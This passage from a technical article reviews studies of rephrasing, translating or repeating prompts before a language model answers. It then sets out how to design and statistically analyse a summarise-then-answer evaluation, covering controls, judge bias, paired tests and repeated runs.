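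In the one-prompt version, the tester adds an instruction such as "Reword and elaborate on the inquiry, then provide an answer." The model rewrites the question and answers it in the same response. In the two-call version, the tester first has a model rephrase and expand the question while keeping all its information. The second prompt contains both the original and the rephrased question, with an instruction to use the answer to the rephrased one to answer the original. Because the model sees the original question in both versions, neither tests whether the rephrased question would be enough by itself.

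The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in October 2023 with the one-prompt version, in percent.

| Task | Questions | Original prompt | Rephrase and Respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was this person born on an even day? | 105 | 54.3 | 93.3 |
| In an even month? | 105 | 58.1 | 84.0 |
| In an even year? | 105 | 57.1 | 89.5 |
| Which of two people was born first? | 104 | 98.4 | 100 |
| CommonsenseQA | 220 | 84.1 | 85.5 |
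| Working out a date | 369 | 69.9 | 75.9 |
| Is this sports sentence plausible? | 220 | 79.6 | 84.5 |
| Join the last letters of two names | 220 | 52.1 | 99.1 |
| Join the last letters of four names | 220 | 21.4 | 86.8 |
| Is the coin still heads up? | 220 | 74.6 | 99.1 |

Six tasks account for 94% of the total gain: the three about even dates, the two about last letters, and the coin task. On the other four, the average gain was 3.5 points, and on CommonsenseQA the gain was three questions out of 220.

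Ambiguity explains the even-date results well. Deng and colleagues took one of GPT-4's rephrasings of the even-month question and used it for all 105 people, which raised accuracy markedly. But an instruction to join the last letters of two names has only one sensible reading, so GPT-4 may have done better on that task because it wrote out some of the working before it answered. Worked examples that show the steps can also bring accuracy on the two-name task to 100% without any rephrasing. When Vicuna-13B, a much weaker model, received GPT-4's rephrasings instead of its own, its accuracy on that task rose only from 5.5% to 10.5%, so an unclear question was not its main difficulty.

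However, rephrasing does more than prompt the model to reason. On StereoSet, a stereotype test in which one of three options is irrelevant, GPT-4 avoided the irrelevant option 84.1% of the time. Telling it to think step by step made no difference, but rephrasing raised the figure to 97.7%.

### Results on newer models

Many newer models reason at length by default, so they have less to gain from a prompt that makes them write before answering. Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, tested eight prompting methods, not including rephrasing, on ten multiple-choice datasets. Five methods that encourage reasoning raised accuracy by 3.9 to 4.7 points for eight models that were not set to reason, but no method changed accuracy by more than 0.51 points for four open-weight reasoning models. On code generation, *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026) reports small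 or negative gains for GPT-4o from worked examples and step-by-step prompts. Rephrase and Respond would probably also help less today on the letter and coin tasks, though it might still help with ambiguous questions.

In *Same Task, Different Statement*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote mathematics, logic and coding problems in three ways, one of which spells out a problem's hidden subgoals. Eight models solved the problems, always with the same step-by-step prompt. Picking the best rewrite of each problem after seeing the results raised accuracy by 27.6% on average. A method that selected which problems to rewrite raised accuracy on those problems by 11.0%, while blindly rewriting a similar share lowered accuracy by 5.6%.

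The 27.6% figure partly reflects luck, because it comes from picking the best attempt afterwards. If a model had an even chance of solving a problem on each attempt and rewriting made no difference, at least one of three attempts would still succeed 87.5% of the time, an apparent gain of 37.5 points. The contrast between selective and blind rewriting is better evidence that rewriting helps on some problems and hurts on others.

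*When to Vote, When to Rewrite* (2026) proposes using disagreement among a model's answers as a sign that a question needs rewriting. This produced more helpful rewrites and fewer harmful ones. Much of the harm occurred on short, clear questions, where the rewrite compressed the question too far and removed or obscured a key condition.

### Translating or captioning first

Translating a question into English first may help because many models have learned mostly from English text. Hu and colleagues trained models on examples that asked them to translate the input into English before answering. They tested the models on XQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, in four languages from the training data and six others. The table shows averages over the ten languages, in percent. FlanCoT is a dataset of worked reasoning examples.

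| Model | Further training | Accuracy | Following rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Ordinary Alpaca | 24.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral-7B | Alpaca, translate first | 36.3 | 57.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | Ordinary Alpaca | 38.5 | 5.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | Alpaca, translate first | 44.7 | 75.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | Alpaca, varied multi-step tasks | 46.1 | 53.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | Ordinary FlanCoT | 46.4 | 5.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | FlanCoT, varied multi-step tasks | 55.8 | 82.0 |

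Every model received the same request to translate first, so the table compares kinds of training. It doesn't show whether translating beats answering directly.

Results on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in 11 languages, are a closer test of whether translating first helps. Llama-3-8B trained on varied multi-step Alpaca instructions scored 26.1% when it reasoned in English without translating and 32.9% when it translated first. A version trained on WizardLM data, whose instructions are more complex but not sequential, rose from 22.9% to 26.9%. Translation can't explain all of these gains, because the WizardLM version also gained 6.0 points on the English problems, which needed no translation.

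Whether translation helps may depend on the form of the answer. *Beyond English* (Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty, 2025) compared prompts left in the original language with prompts partly or fully translated into English by Google Translate. The published improvements imply that GPT-3.5 did better with full translation in 9 of 11 languages when judging whether one sentence followed from another, but better with the original in 10 of 11 when finding an answer in a passage. In Russian, its word-overlap score on the passage task was about 0.65 with the original and 0.17 with the translation. This is probably because a label such as "contradiction" is easy to translate, while an answer taken from an English passage has to be translated back and may no longer match the original words.

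Translating only selected parts of the prompt often beat translating all of it or none of it. But Mondshine and colleagues report the best of up to 24 combinations for each language, which favours the selective approach for the same reason that picking the best rewrite afterwards favours rewriting. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how much current multilingual models gain from translation.

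Hu and colleagues also trained InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B, a model that takes images and text, to describe an image before answering a question about it. Compared with ordinary training, this raised accuracy from 61.3% to 63.4% on VQAv2, the benchmark used for training, and from 47.0% to 48.9% on a second benchmark, GQA. This training also included image descriptions that the ordinary training did not, so the gain may come from the extra data.

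### A second look at the documents

Yu, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing Multi-Hop Reasoning Potential in Large Language Models*, studied questions that require facts from several documents. A language model processes text from left to right. If the first document describes a film director and the second reveals that this person made the film in the question, the model processes the first document before it reaches the fact that makes it relevant. Repeating the documents lets the model process the first one again with the second already in its context.

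Llama-3.1-8B answered questions from 2WikiMultihopQA with and without a second copy of the documents. In some conditions, the second copy was the same model's paraphrase or summary of each document, and the originals stayed in the prompt. The table gives word-overlap scores for four types of question and their mean.

| Second copy | Compositional | Comparison | Inference | Bridge-comparison | Mean |
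|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1 | 55.8 | 40.8 | 34.9 | 42.4 |
| Exact copy | 48.2 | 58.1 | 44.8 | 65.1 | 54.1 |
| Paraphrase | 48.2 | 61.2 | 42.3 | 57.2 | 52.2 |
| Summary | 48.4 | 61.7 | 40.4 | 64.8 | 53.8 |
| Exact text, documents shuffled | 51.3 | 63.4 | 43.3 | 66.0 | 56.0 |

Most of the gain came from simply having a second copy. Summaries did almost as well as exact copies on average, but they eliminated the benefit on inference questions. Shuffling the documents without rewording them had the best mean of these conditions, which supports the idea that document order matters. Since the originals were always visible, the experiment doesn't show how well the model would have done with the summaries alone.

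### When the model sees only the rewrite

*MultiQ&A* (Cho and Watson, 2025) directly tests two-call rewriting with the original question hidden from the call that answers the rewrite. GPT-3.5-turbo rewrote each question in five "radically different ways", and separate calls answered the original and each rewrite with the same answer options. Across about 82,000 multiple-choice questions, accuracy was 76.3% on the originals and averaged 71.8% over all six versions, which implies about 71% for the rewrites alone.

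Some rewrites changed the question. One original question was about what breaks down decaying plant material in moist forests, but a rewrite was about what type of forest such organisms live in.

Taking the most common of the six answers raised accuracy back to 76.8%. On MathQA, a mathematics benchmark, this vote reached 54.7% on the test questions, up from 47.7% with the original wording. This doesn't prove that the rewording helped, because the model answered at a temperature of 1, and voting over six answers to the unchanged question might have cancelled out as many random errors. Cho and Watson did not run that comparison.

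### Added information

A rewrite can also help by adding information that the original left out. In *Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context* (2026), the rewritten questions appear to draw on background material designed not to reveal the answer, and accuracy rose by an average of 13 percentage points. The data processing inequality doesn't rule out such a gain, because the background is a second source of information. A model that rewrites a question without such a source can add only what it already knows or makes up.

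*Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) shows the risk of adding details when rewriting an input. Models rewrote patients' own accounts of their symptoms before answering medical questions, which raised average accuracy by 2.2 points across 11 models. But in an audited sample, each clinically relevant detail that a rewrite added lowered the probability of a correct answer by 1.0 point. A twelfth model, OpenBioLLM-8B, lost 37.9 points of accuracy. A program could read only 23% of its answers after rewriting, and the paper suggests that medical fine-tuning had weakened the model's ability to follow instructions.

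The wording of the rewriting prompt affects how often rewriting does harm. *Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (2026) compared two prompts for rewriting search queries about finance. A prompt that preserved technical terms and allowed no new constraints harmed 23.6% of queries, while one that encouraged free expansion harmed 42.4%. The study measured search results, so it is indirect evidence about answers, but it is relevant here because Rephrase and Respond also asks the model to expand the question.

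### Why model-written paraphrases can raise scores

In *Brittlebench*, Llama 3.1 8B scored about 3 points higher on the best of three kinds of GPT-4o paraphrase than on the original wording. Romanou and colleagues suggest that the paraphrases may use more standard wording, or that models may prefer machine-written text, much as model judges tend to prefer their own output, but they tested neither explanation. A simple preference for text from the same developer doesn't fit the results, because GPT-5's score fell more on GPT-4o's paraphrases than any other tested model's did.

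*RePro* (2026) gives some support to the first explanation. It rewrote mathematics problems and kept only versions that passed checks of their validity and answers. Some models improved, which the paper attributes to clearer conditions, more standard notation and less reliance on diagrams. But many others did worse, especially small ones. Qwen2-1.5B lost 21.1 points on the easiest problems, so a valid rewrite by a model does not necessarily make a problem easier.

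### Tested and untested explanations

Rephrase and Respond and the GPQA summarisation experiment had opposite results, but they differed in several ways, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most. Rephrase and Respond kept the original question in the prompt, asked the model to expand it, and included ambiguous questions. In the GPQA experiment, the answering model received only a shortened version of a dense scientific question. The table sets out the evidence for four possible causes of a gain.

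| Possible cause | Closest evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The original stays visible | Deng and colleagues kept it and saw gains; Cho and Watson hid it and saw losses | Inference, since the models, prompts and tasks also differed |
| The rewrite resolves an ambiguity | One clearer wording of the even-month question helped GPT-4 across 105 people | Tested on one kind of question |
| The rewrite adds reliable information and removes little | Free expansion harmed more search queries than minimal rewriting did | Tested for search; mostly inference for answers |
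| The model has practised such sequences | Hu and colleagues trained the same base models with and without them | Tested, though the training data also differed in other ways |

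## Designing a test that separates the causes of failure

A single score from a summarise-then-answer test can't show whether the model lost points because of the summary, the extra work or the new wording. To find out, a tester can give the model the same questions under several conditions that each change one thing.

### Control conditions

The one-prompt version needs three conditions. The scores below are invented, for a model that answers the same 300 questions under each.

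| Condition | Request | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Answer the question. | 246 | 82% |
| Copy | Copy the question word for word, then answer it. | 240 | 80% |
| Summary | Summarise the question, then answer it. | 225 | 75% |

An exact copy leaves the question unchanged, so the 2-point gap between the first two conditions is the loss from doing any extra step before answering. A further 5 points are lost when the model summarises the question instead of copying it. Without the copy condition, the tester would attribute all 7 points to summarising.

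Copying the prompt can also improve accuracy. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, included each prompt twice in the input and tested seven models without reasoning. Accuracy rose significantly in 47 of 70 model-benchmark combinations and fell significantly in none. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help, so the gain came from the repeated text. When the models reasoned step by step, repetition made no significant difference in 22 of 28 combinations. *Replay Before You Reply* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Qwen2.5-32B, which gained 3.09 points when it answered directly and 0.67 with default prompts. In *mmPISA-bench* (2026), repetition helped a GPT model without reasoning but not Claude Haiku. The tester supplied the copy in these experiments, so a model that has to write its own may gain less.

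If a model scores 80% with no first step, 84% after copying the input and 79% after summarising it, the summary score is 1 point lower than the score with no first step and 5 points lower than the copy score. Only the 5-point difference compares two kinds of first step. A summary is also shorter than a copy, so a tester who suspects that length matters can add a length-matched condition, as Qi and colleagues did for their constraints.

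The two-call version needs different controls, because the second call sees only the text it receives.

| Text in the second call | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The original question | 246 | 82% |
| A summary that a person has checked | 237 | 79% |
| The model's own summary | 210 | 70% |

The first two rows form a single-step robustness check, and the 3-point gap between them measures sensitivity to wording when no necessary information is missing. The next 9 points measure the damage done by the model's own rewriting, provided that the two summaries have similar lengths and styles. The checker can keep them similar by starting from the model's summary and repairing only its faults.

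### What to record for each question

Average scores show how large each loss is, but finding its cause requires a record of every answer. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library that analyses test results from a table with one row per answer and columns for the item, the model, the score and, where needed, the subset and the run number. A two-step test also needs columns for the condition, the full intermediate text and the five yes-or-no marks below. The rows below show some common patterns.

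| Both steps attempted | Meaning kept | Options intact | Format valid | Answer correct | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | – | Yes | Yes | The model skipped the summary |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | The summary changed the question |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | The summary lost or reordered options |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | The model gave the right answer in the wrong form |
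| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | The second step failed |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | The model recovered or guessed |

"Answer correct" refers to the content of the reply, so a strict parser gives a point only when the last two marks are both "yes".

These explanations are likely but not certain, because a model that fails after a bad summary might have failed on the original question too. The tester can check by repairing the fault, such as by restoring a missing NOT, and rerunning the second call several times. If the model now usually answers correctly, the fault probably caused the error.

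### Judging the intermediate text

The person or model judging whether the intermediate summary preserves the question's meaning should see the original question and the summary, but not the tested model's final answer. A judge who knows the answer was wrong may look harder for faults in the summary, which would make bad summaries seem to cause more errors than they do.

Model judges can be influenced in this way. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with and without a note that included a randomly chosen low score from an earlier attempt. Seven models gave lower grades with the note, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's fell by 0.71 on average. They tested a warning to disregard the note with one model on one grading task, and it did not reduce the shift in grades, although a warning did improve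 accuracy in a separate experiment with category labels. Hiding the final answer is therefore safer than asking the judge to ignore it.

The judge may know the correct answer, since the standard Romanou and colleagues use is whether that answer has stayed the same. Marking is more consistent if the details each question needs are listed before the test. For a question about the museum's opening days, the list would include the exception for Monday.

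The tester can measure the judge's own errors by mixing in exact copies, sound summaries and summaries with planted faults. Suppose the judge passes 98% of the sound texts, 30% of the planted faults and 84% of the model's summaries. If s is the true share of sound summaries, then

0.84 = 0.98s + 0.30(1 − s)

and s is about 0.79. This correction assumes that the model's real faults are as easy to spot as the planted ones.

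A model used as both rewriter and judge may also favor its own output. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question with authorship hidden. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did, and all eight models showed this bias. Differences in answer quality can't explain it, because the comparison is between rankings of the same answer.

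*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that ten models did not favour their own material when they judged it blind and it carried no trace of writing style. Labelling material as the judge's own or another's changed the scores, even when the label was false. This suggests removing labels, but a model may still favour the style of a summary it wrote. A model that misread a question while summarising it may also misread it the same way while judging.

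A judge from another model family reduces these risks. If only one model is available as a judge, the tester can compare how often it passes its own faulty summaries with how often it passes equally faulty ones from a model of similar ability. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes this kind of baseline because hard questions can also cause a judge to misjudge answers. Adding more judges is of limited help. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that majority voting is unreliable when judges make the same mistakes.

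### Paired statistics

In the one-prompt example, accuracy fell from 80% after copying to 75% after summarising. Suppose 30 answers went from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right. McNemar's test compares these two counts, b and c:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = 15² / 45 = 5.0

The p-value is about 0.025, so a difference this large would be unusual if summarising and copying had the same effect. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a more cautious version of the test that subtracts 1 from the difference between b and c before squaring. This gives a test statistic of 4.36 and a p-value of about 0.037.

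Pairing matters here. If the tester treated 80% and 75% as scores on two unrelated sets of 300 questions, the p-value would be about 0.14.

The standard error of the paired difference is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n, or 2.2 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about 0.7 to 9.3 points. The interval excludes zero, but it is too wide to give a precise estimate of the drop. If the true drop is 5 points and 15% of answers change, a test with 300 questions would reach p < 0.05 only about 60% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 470 questions.

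The 2-point gap between direct answering and copying is less certain. If 12 answers got worse and 6 got better, the exact version of McNemar's test, which is better for counts this small, gives a p-value of 0.24.

The protocol produces four gaps, and testing all of them raises the chance of a false alarm. Holm's correction accounts for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. If an adjusted value would be lower than the one before it, it is raised to match. Suppose the 9-point gap in the two-call version has a p-value of 0.0003 and the 5-point gap has the next smallest, 0.025. The adjusted values are about 0.001 and 0.075, so the 5-point gap no longer meets the usual threshold of 0.05.

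A tester who cares mainly about one gap should name it before running the test. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) separates 28 comparisons planned in writing from 12 exploratory ones and reports corrections for both the planned set and the full 40. The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of models tested. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) extends paired analysis to several models by fitting one statistical model to all the scores.

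### Repeated runs and hidden changes

Some of the 45 changed answers might have changed even if the tester had sent the same prompt again. *Calculation and rejection diverge* includes a retest in which Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed items in the first run and 8 in the second, but gave the same verdict on only 11 of them. Running the direct condition twice shows how much change to expect from chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar check that compares two samples from the same model.

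Averaging several answers per question reduces the noise from random variation in a model's answers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Two answers per question cut the variance of the average score by a third, and four cut it by half. More answers can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates the benefit for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With one answer per question, two typical models must differ by about 11 points to reach p < 0.05, or by 8 if their scores are paired question by question. With both pairing and averaging, a difference of 2 to 4 points is enough.

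Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for repeated sampling. Miller points out that it can change the model's average score, or turn random variation into fixed differences between questions that repeated sampling can't remove.

Repeating both steps of the test, with five summaries of each question and four answers to each summary, shows where the variation arises. If all four answers to one summary are wrong and most answers to the other summaries are right, that summary is probably at fault. Repeating only the answering step would make the result depend on a single summary.

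The tester should average the 20 answers to each question before comparing conditions question by question, because they do not count as 20 independent questions. These averages can be compared with a paired t-test but not with McNemar's test.

Even a precise average can hide many changes. Let Δᵢ be the change in the share of right answers to question i. Zhang and colleagues, whose study added irrelevant text to questions, define instability as the average size of the change, ignoring its direction:

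instability = (1/n) Σ |Δᵢ|

GPT-4.1's average accuracy on MMLU-Pro did not change, because gains on some questions cancelled out losses on others. But its instability was 4.3%, and its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by 19.7 points.

Randomness alone makes instability positive, so it needs a correction. If a model has an even chance of answering a question correctly and answers it once in each condition, the two results will differ half the time even if the conditions are identical. Zhang and colleagues estimated this background level by repeatedly drawing artificial "before" and "after" groups from the answers to the unaltered question, then subtracted it from the measured instability. A tester with too few runs to do this can at least report the two counts, such as 30 and 15, next to the 5-point drop.

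### Current tools

None of the recent tools runs the whole protocol, but two cover parts of it. The IBM service described in *perturber* (Tran, 2026) applies one change to a text per call. It offers 68 changes, including typos, spacing, paraphrases and round-trip translation, as well as a control that returns the text unaltered. To combine changes, the user passes the output of one call to the next, and the order matters. Capitalising "hello world" and then joining the words gives "HelloWorld", while the reverse order gives "Helloworld".

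The service does not answer questions or score answers, so the tester has to add the second step. Unlike changes made by a program, those made by a language model are not exactly repeatable, which is another reason to store every intermediate text. Tran used a model judge to check whether the changes preserve meaning, but on only six inputs. The judge passed one example in which "What is the capital of France" became a text that begins "Why did the capital of France". A tester should check the output instead of relying on the label.

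*Perturber* also shows the value of keeping the result for each question. In early tests on ARC-Challenge, swapping easily confused words such as "their" and "there" barely changed any model's average accuracy but changed around fifty of each model's answers.

*TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) addresses the large number of possible combinations. Four kinds of change at six levels each, including "none", give 6⁴ = 1,296 configurations. TESTNAV searches for those that lower accuracy a lot while keeping the input close to the original. It looks for the Pareto front, the configurations that no other can beat on one goal without doing worse on the other. An evolutionary algorithm keeps the best candidates, varies them and repeats until it has used up its budget.

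TESTNAV found the full front up to 2.15 times faster than rival methods, after trying between 36% and 89% of the configurations. On paraphrase detection, the task closest to a two-step test, a simpler genetic algorithm found the front sooner on average. The experiments used an image classifier, a 2-billion-parameter code generator and RoBERTa, an older text classifier, so they don't show how well the method works for instruction-following models.

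Applying TESTNAV to summaries would require a different measure of similarity. For text, it uses overlapping characters or BERTScore, both of which can miss a dropped "not". A search for large losses at high similarity would therefore tend to select summaries whose meaning had been reversed and report them as robustness failures. The tester would need to use the task-based check of meaning instead. They would also need to retest the worst configurations on new questions, because some of the largest drops the search finds will be due to chance.

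### Objections to the test

The two-call version partly measures summarising skill rather than the ability to follow instructions or answer questions, and the tester can't tell how much from the score alone. Using the checked summaries removes the model's own summarising from the result. With two or more models, the tester can also swap their summaries. Suppose model A scores 78% on its own summaries and 70% on model B's, while B scores 76% on A's summaries and 68% on its own. A's overall lead is 10 points, of which 8 come from better summaries and 2 from better answering.

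He and colleagues also varied the two roles separately, and the answering model mattered even less for questions about company filings than for those about patient records. Enlarging it from 70 billion to 405 billion parameters improved accuracy on the filings by no more than 1%. If a product summarises its input before answering, its developers also need to measure how well it summarises.

A second objection is that "summarise, then answer" doesn't specify what the summary must keep. A person might reasonably drop the answer options, especially if they didn't know the summary would replace the original. The tester can add a condition with a fuller instruction, such as "Shorten this item for a reader who will see only your version. Keep everything needed to answer it, including the options and the reply instruction, but do not answer it." If the score rises from 70% to 77%, the vague request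 accounts for 7 points of the loss. Clearer instructions may not remove the rest, since Belem and colleagues found that telling models to preserve the certainty of claims prevented only some changes in certainty.

On easy benchmarks, strong models may all score near 100% even when the summaries are poor, because a model that already knows the answer can recover it from a badly damaged text. A small drop in score might therefore mean that the summaries were good or that the model didn't need them. Researchers can distinguish these cases by measuring the share of summaries that kept their meaning.

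Harder questions help only up to a point. Zhang and colleagues note that GPT-4.1 looked stable on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark, partly because its initial score was only 3.8% and had little room to fall. Questions about supplied passages with invented names and figures are a better choice, since a model can't answer them from memory. The tester can check this by asking the questions without the passages. If the model still scores well above chance, its answers depend on something other than the text, and the benchmark is a poor test of what a summary preserves.
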